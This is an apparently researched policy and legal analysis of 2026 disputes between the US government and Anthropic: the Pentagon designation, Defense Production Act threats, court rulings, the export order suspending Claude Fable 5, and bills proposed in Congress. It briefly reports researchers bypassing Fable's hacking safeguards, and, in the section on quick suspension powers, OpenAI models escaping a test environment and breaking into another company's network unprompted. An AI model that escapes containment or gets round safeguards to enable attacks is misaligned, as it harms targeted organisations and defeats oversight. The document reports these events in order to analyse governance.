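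OpenAI may also have kept more control than its contract suggests, because it runs the model itself and its filters could block a request before any dispute over whether the request is lawful. The contract language OpenAI has disclosed doesn't settle what happens if the filters block something lawful. Altman seems to expect the Pentagon to tolerate the filters only as long as OpenAI's models are the best available. He told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

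Very little is known about xAI's agreement. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, mentions that xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and that other leading developers had done so for unclassified work. He published this on 25 February, two days before Anthropic's designation, so the designation cannot explain why they accepted. Having other suppliers left the Pentagon with less to lose from a break with Anthropic, which helps to explain why it punished the company.

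The theory also predicts that developers resist open-ended discretion more than narrow, checkable demands. Anthropic behaved that way, but the others did not. When a competitor is ready to sign, a developer may accept a vague obligation so that it isn't left out. A model with one company and one government omits this pressure.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that the elected president and Congress should decide, within the law, how the armed forces operate, rather than the unelected management of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says. On this view, adding limits that a supplier writes and interprets places the company's judgment above the law.

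The military also has a practical reason to distrust a supplier that can restrict uses mid-operation, as Endrias and Rozenshtein grant even though they think the designation unlawful. Soldiers could die if a model refused a request at the wrong moment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what many defence contractors do (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions he described are much wider than the two prohibitions in the court's account and hard to reconcile with them.

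Anthropic's first argument is that a seller is free to decide what it sells. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it signed, and Anthropic says they "have not affected a single government mission to date". A buyer who comes to dislike a supplier's terms can let the contract run out and go to a competitor. Requiring uses to be lawful also protects people less than it may seem to. Congress has passed no substantive rules on military AI, so "any lawful use" includes many uses that legislators have never considered. The government is also the first to interpret the law, and a contractor who disagrees usually gets a hearing months or years later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported on a brief supporting Anthropic, in which seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop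 its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting.

If the military has not yet adopted a developer's system, a refusal to sell leaves it no worse off than before. Once commanders rely on the system, a refusal can stop an operation and so amount to a veto. Anthropic was in a position to hold up the government in this way. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that officials would have used "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement.

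The Pentagon's argument is therefore a good reason to remove Claude from military systems, or never to have installed it on those terms, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic's argument supports a right to decline work but not a right to remain in the Pentagon's supply chain. Rozenshtein and Tillipman both want Congress to settle the underlying question by statute. If such a statute had existed, the two sides would not have had to negotiate the question under a three-day deadline.

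### The threat to compel Anthropic

The Defense Production Act gives the president several powers over private industry, some much stronger than others. President Biden had already used the Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, but he relied only on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel production.

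The milder power in Title I lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's. For Anthropic, this would mean serving the Pentagon first, with the same Claude that other customers get. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.

The Defense Production Act's stronger powers let the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since, so courts have said little about its limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court who has studied the Act, doubts that it lets the government order products that a company does not ordinarily make. Some federal agencies think it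 does.

Whether the stronger powers would have worked depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. Rozenshtein distinguishes two possibilities.

1. The same model on new terms. The Pentagon takes Claude as it is but without the contractual limits. The government would argue that a product stays the same when only its conditions of sale change. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers Claude without them to nobody. The regulations give Anthropic some help, because a company may normally reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override that rule, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the wording tilts slightly towards the government.

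2. Forced retraining. The Pentagon orders Anthropic to train the restrictions out of the model. This looks much more like a new product, although the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the Pentagon would start from a better position. Against that, courts have recently been sceptical when agencies claim sweeping powers from ambiguous laws. An order to retrain Claude might also violate the First Amendment, if training a model counts as a form of expression, and that question is unsettled.

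Refusing an order under the Act is a crime. Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and sought a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win such a case, because the legal uncertainty was itself leverage. The acceptance rule from the previous section supports this only in part. A developer that thinks the government is equally likely to have a 10 or a 70 per cent chance of winning in court has the same expected loss as one that knows the chance is 40 per cent. Uncertainty helps the government if its case would otherwise be clearly hopeless, or if the developer's managers would accept worse terms to avoid a gamble.

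Another weakness of this threat was that an order under the Act would at worst have taken from Anthropic roughly what the Pentagon was asking it to give. If the order had a 40 per cent chance of surviving, refusing left Anthropic a 60 per cent chance of conceding nothing. Its staff and customers would probably also have forgiven it more readily for obeying an order than for agreeing voluntarily. Such a threat works only if refusing brings some further loss, for example if the government would then order the retraining too. Anthropic refused two days after the meeting, and the Pentagon apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, which threatened the company's other business.

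The two threats also contradicted each other. The first made sense only if the military could not do without Claude, and the second only if Claude was too dangerous to keep. They can be partly reconciled, because a supplier's unreliability is dangerous when the military depends on it. But that is a better reason to replace Claude gradually than to ban it immediately.

The government's power to compel companies under the Defense Production Act has probably survived for now. Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A Senate Appropriations Committee draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap law containing these extensions on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee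 Authority*. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that he used the Act on 22 October to support oil production, which suggests that the extension took effect. If Congress lets the Act lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place orders under existing ones.

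### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth's 27 February announcement did not make clear which law he was using. On 3 March he signed a formal determination based on two laws. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
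| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Warning to the company | None | Normally notice and a chance to respond |
| Review by a court | Barred if the government restricts disclosure of its reasons | By the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | A Californian judge struck the designation down in August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September 2026 |

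Both laws concern what the government buys. Section 3252, for example, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from competing for a contract and tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on a sensitive system. Neither law lets it forbid all commercial activity between a contractor and Anthropic, which is what Hegseth announced. Congress had to pass a statute to impose a comparable restriction on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

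The announced bar was still the most dangerous part of the threat, because Amazon and Google are large military contractors and also provide much of the computing power Anthropic runs on. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic could not have operated. Endrias and Rozenshtein compared the policy to a partial nationalisation, in which a government takes the technology if it can and otherwise destroys the company as a warning to others. The comparison is loose, since the state acquired nothing, but a government that can cut off a company's suppliers has much of the power an owner would have.

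They also predicted, on 2 March, that the designation would not survive in court. They argued mainly that an "adversary" must have hostile intent, which a supplier openly disputing contract terms lacks, and that Hegseth's insults showed a wish to punish. Both arguments later succeeded against the designation under section 3252, the law they assumed he had used. They gave less attention to section 4713 because its ordinary procedure seemed incompatible with a designation that took effect at once.

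### The court rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged the first designation and President Trump's order in a federal district court in San Francisco, and the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March the San Francisco court issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while the case continued, so Anthropic remained blacklisted despite the injunction.

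The Californian case ended in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was invalid under section 3252 and violated the First Amendment, because officials had retaliated against the company for its public statements. She found that they had acted on "a desire to make a public example" of it. Her injunction is now permanent. On 3 September the Pentagon correctly said that a designation still stood. Her ruling did not cover the designation under section 4713.

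The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation two to one on 25 September, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority. They asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. Because section 4713 refers to "any person", they held that the government did not have to show malice.

The majority relied on rather modest evidence. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to the potential operation mentioned above. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, which is true of every developer that sells a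 model to the government. If the ruling stands, the designation power therefore covers the whole industry, and a developer's protection depends on how the secretary views its behaviour.

The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the required notice, reasoning that the error had made no difference. They accepted that no milder measure was available. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as section 3252.

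The two courts reached opposite results on the same facts partly because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit distinguished Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 rather than rejecting it. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The refusal was plainly the immediate cause, but Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the measure, which makes the D.C. Circuit's finding hard to accept in full.

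In practice, contractors face a narrower ban than Hegseth announced, but they must still remove Anthropic's products from defence work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as already binding and to check their indirect uses of Claude as well. Some will presumably find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

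Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The 17 former officials supported the request, noting that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination. A think tank close to the president backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government told the court on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need a rehearing.

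The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin support for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

Using two laws at once also strengthened the original threat. If each designation has an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving in court, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one survives. The chances were not really independent here, since both cases depended on the same events, but a government that needs to win only once still has a better chance with two attempts.

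### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.7 per cent of that revenue a year. If the Pentagon had threatened only to stop buying, Anthropic could have refused its demands at little cost.

The acceptance rule shows how much the designation added. Apart from the size of the contract, the losses and probabilities below are assumptions. Each row counts only losses not already counted in the rows above.

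| What Anthropic could lose | Loss if it happens | Chance the government acts | Chance the measure lasts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract | $200 million | 100% | 100% | $200 million |
| Contractors' defence-related business, at a tenth of annual revenue | $1.4 billion | 80% | 50% | $560 million |
| All dealings with military contractors, cloud suppliers included, at a full year's revenue | $14 billion | 80% | 5% | $560 million |

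The total is $1.32 billion, more than six times the value of the contract, so on these numbers refusal made sense only if accepting would have cost Anthropic even more. The total is very sensitive to the last row, and would rise to $3 billion if the chance that the complete bar would last were 20 per cent instead of 5. A month without cloud computing would have cost about $1.2 billion in sales, even if a judge had then restored it. But as shareholders in Anthropic, Amazon and Google had a strong reason to wait for the courts.

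The harm from accepting is harder to estimate, but the reaction to OpenAI's deal suggests that Anthropic risked losing staff and customers. With hindsight, $1.32 billion is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its November offer price, so even slightly more difficulty keeping good researchers could have outweighed it. Accepting might not have protected Anthropic much either, because the clause would have left later decisions to the Pentagon, and the memorandum already hinted at objections to technical safeguards. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar "any lawful" clause for its own contracts.

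Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed the company's estimate, and a plaintiff has a reason to estimate high. If it is roughly right, the assumptions in the table were too optimistic. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. With thousands of other customers, it had much better alternatives to military work than a traditional defence contractor, which could go bankrupt if excluded.

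The Pentagon got part of what it wanted. It has suppliers that accept "any lawful use", and it has established, for now, that it can exclude one that does not. But it has lost the use of Claude for what Michael called "war activities". The government was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, which Michael described in May as a separate national security matter. The day after the share listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it would not permit the uses the military needed.

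## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the American government used export law, which normally governs what leaves the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The Commerce Department required a licence for every foreign user. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so in practice it needed a licence to offer the model to anyone. Anthropic obeyed within five hours, although it had refused the Pentagon's demands in February and gone to court.

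### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

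On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's motives were open to question because it is an investor in Anthropic, a supplier and a competitor, but a person familiar with the talks said that the administration had asked for its views. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) draws on anonymous officials and people close to the companies for its account of what happened next. On Friday senior officials met at the White House and, after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), felt they had proof. They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. Over three calls he argued that the bypass was narrow and left most of the safeguards intact. By the company's account, officials first asked for him around noon, which left them about five hours to persuade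 him. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, one official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, a blog post named after Anthropic's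 announcement, that he lost access at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

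### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules for exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Most of the controls are public and apply to every exporter, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

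Export law can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule, which does not apply to citizens or lawful residents, is why the letter covered engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department require a licence for items that foreign military intelligence might obtain, and he named China and Russia among the concerns, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The law firm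 Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for that.

The bigger legal difficulty is that answering a prompt might not count as an export. A user sends Fable text and gets text back, but never receives the weights. The bureau itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's powers to remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau currently lacks that power.

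The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one. The essay also considers a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Pentagon's threats, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This is a better argument for blocking certain answers than for banning a whole model.

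The department's procedure is also open to challenge. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what the customer was suing for.

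The theory of incomplete contracts predicts that governments will press hardest on points the text doesn't cover, and this case fits that prediction better than the Pentagon's does. Congress had never specified whether using a model from abroad is an export. The department settled the question in its own favour, and Anthropic had to comply before it could dispute the decision.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

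The government was concerned that Fable's safeguards could fail and expose the hacking skills of the underlying model. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and to demonstrate how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the order did not block access to any ability that other models lacked. The government has not published the evidence that would let outsiders check.

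Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the product customers got back was slightly worse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising, because the weakness of the earlier safeguards had supposedly justified a worldwide shutdown. However, this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and CAISI may have attached qualifications that the company left out.

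In the same statement, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
2. It will report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, let the government test the fixes, and share its threat reports before publication.
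3. It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
4. It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Lutnick's description is vaguer and potentially broader. He wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither side has explained what happens if they disagree about a release.

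The theory predicts that developers accept narrow, checkable demands before open-ended ones. Anthropic accepted some of each. The classifier is very easy to check, since officials can try the technique and count how often the classifier fails. The promise to cooperate on releases is open-ended, though it gives the government much less power than a veto would.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. If weaker models can do the same things, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute because both sides would be using the same four measures.

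### Early access on paper and in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for new models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, gave officials 60 days to design it. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

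The executive order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But this disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence ten days later without contradicting the order.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, directs the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay" (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It has no clause on access before release, so a company could satisfy it by supplying the agencies on launch day. But agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to switch off a system that soldiers depend on. The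 Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many observers see this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Instrument | What it asks of a developer | Is it binding? | What refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Up to 30 days' early access and a joint choice of first users | No | Nothing under the order itself |
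| NSPM-11, 5 June | Dependable supply to security agencies | On the agencies, which can pass its terms on through contracts | National security contracts and subcontracts, after repeated conduct |
| Export letter, 12 June | A licence before any foreigner gets access | Yes, on the company named | Criminal and civil penalties |

In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A developer can therefore refuse to join the early-access programme, but it risks restrictions on its models if it does. Suppose early access delays a launch and costs a developer $200 million, while a shutdown like Fable's would cost it $1 billion. The developer should take part if refusing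 would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 20 percentage points. After June, a cautious board could easily believe that refusing would raise the risk by that much.

### Why Anthropic obeyed this time

The contrast with February is smaller than it looks. Anthropic refused the request to withdraw Fable, as it had refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and complied only when the request became a legal order. In February the government gave Anthropic no such order to obey, because the supply-chain designation bound others.

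Anthropic had three days to answer the Pentagon, but Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, on a Friday evening. Any conversation with a foreign user after that might have been an offence, and a court was unlikely to hear the company before Monday.

Anthropic had a reasonable legal case but could not easily use it. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a company must argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic had also learned from the Pentagon litigation that a good argument may not bring quick relief, whereas the talks over Fable took only 18 days.

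A lasting ban would have put much more revenue at risk than the Pentagon contract had been worth. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so 18 days without any sales would have cost $2.2 billion. The actual loss must have been far lower, because the other models stayed available and Fable had been on sale for only three days. If a tenth of sales depended on the two models, the loss was about $220 million, though nobody outside the company knows the real share. A long ban would have done more harm because, as Axios observed, investors value Anthropic and OpenAI on the assumption that the whole world will adopt their newest models.

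The Pentagon wanted lasting permission for uses that Anthropic considered wrong, whereas the Commerce Department wanted a product taken off the market for safety reasons, and Anthropic could put it back later. Anthropic believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, so it would have looked strange defying the first such order it received, even if it thought the evidence was poor.

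The order's immediate effect and the threat of prosecution are probably enough to explain why Anthropic complied that evening, but they don't explain why it then chose to negotiate and let a customer sue. The nature of the demand seems a better explanation, because a filter could settle a dispute about safeguards but not one about who decides how the military uses Claude.

### Swift discretion or a published process

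If a model is dangerous, an official who can act within a day has an advantage, because attackers can exploit a software flaw within hours, while a hearing takes weeks. A government can also restore a safe model it suspended by mistake, but it cannot undo an attack on a hospital. Publishing the evidence may show attackers what to try. The case for acting quickly grew stronger in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators cited this incident and concluded that the government "cannot be passive".

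These are good arguments for a power to suspend a model over a weekend, but a much weaker defence of how the government used its power in June. The government had not given Anthropic specific written reasons by the time the order took effect, and it published no test that the company had to pass to get its models back. Nationality was a poor guide to risk, since a bypass is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The order also took Mythos 5 from network defenders, though the reported bypass concerned the filters on Fable. Officials can rightly reply that Mythos was the more dangerous model in foreign hands, but it was already restricted to selected partners.

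Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called for a statutory power to block releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company argued that no developer can rule out every narrow bypass, so the standard applied to Fable would essentially stop all new models. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, and in rules that bind its competitors equally. But the four House members, who had no product to sell, asked for much the same things. They asked who decides, what would get the order lifted, and whether the department had tested comparable models by the same standard.

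Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a public rule need not reveal secret methods. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls on encryption used to specify the key lengths they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Mayer Brown suggests a similar published control for AI, based on technical parameters. The government could still act quickly under a rule that let emergency suspensions lapse after a couple of weeks unless officials gave reasons that a judge could review. Some bills before Congress would create a statutory power to suspend models.

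### What other developers did afterwards

OpenAI changed its release practice within two weeks. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called it a "short-term step" towards wider release. General access followed about two weeks later.

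Anthropic and OpenAI had both staged the release of earlier models with hacking capabilities, limiting access to partners the companies chose themselves. By mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations would get the newest models, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may choose the first customers without formally approving a launch.

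The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that it covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. If developers have to wait for review only when they keep control of their weights, the framework gives them a slight incentive to release the weights, and no government can switch off a model that thousands of people have already copied. On 29 September six leading AI companies also signed a voluntary one-page White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

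The order against Fable was probably only one of the reasons for OpenAI's change. The executive order had already proposed early access and jointly chosen partners, and OpenAI might have agreed to both anyway. But OpenAI received the government's request while its main competitor's best model was offline. De Mooy thinks developers had probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

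## Licensing and suspension powers proposed in Congress

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to take Claude Fable 5 offline, because no statute clearly allowed it to stop a model. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would. The bills cover much the same dangers but differ in who would decide the questions the statute leaves open. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

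Under a reporting requirement, a developer must disclose information regardless of what officials think of it. Under an audit requirement, a developer is penalised or stopped if an outside examiner finds its precautions inadequate. A licensing requirement makes the developer wait for permission that an official can refuse, whereas a suspension power lets the developer proceed until the government intervenes.

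| Proposal | What a developer must do | Who could stop a model | Who decides the open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, hire a licensed auditor | Nobody, under the draft itself | The auditors and the office that licenses them |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Much the same, with duties that grow with the company | The commerce secretary | The secretary, with limited review by a court |
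| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Keep the technical ability to shut its models down | The homeland security secretary | The secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| National AI Charter Act (framework, October) | Obtain a charter, and approval for each high-risk system | Congress, a new authority and federal inspectors | Congress, at least every ten years |

### Reports and audits

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor with a government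 licence. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, lists no power to suspend a model.

In return, the draft would have given developers a three-year override of state laws aimed at the development of AI models. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan hoped a shorter freeze, combined with audits, would make the trade acceptable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

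The sponsors later divided the draft by subject and moved the safety rules into a separate bill, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 23 July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
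| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

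The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. No instrument can measure that balance of benefit and risk, so in practice the verifier would decide it, supervised by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would license verifiers and could revoke their licences.

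Yet the bill does not require a developer to pass the verifier's assessment. If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The verifier then has a week to judge whether that response is adequate, and its opinion goes to the Under Secretary. The developer can be fined for refusing access, failing to answer or breaking its own published framework, but not for a poor assessment alone. Later regulations might require corrective action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

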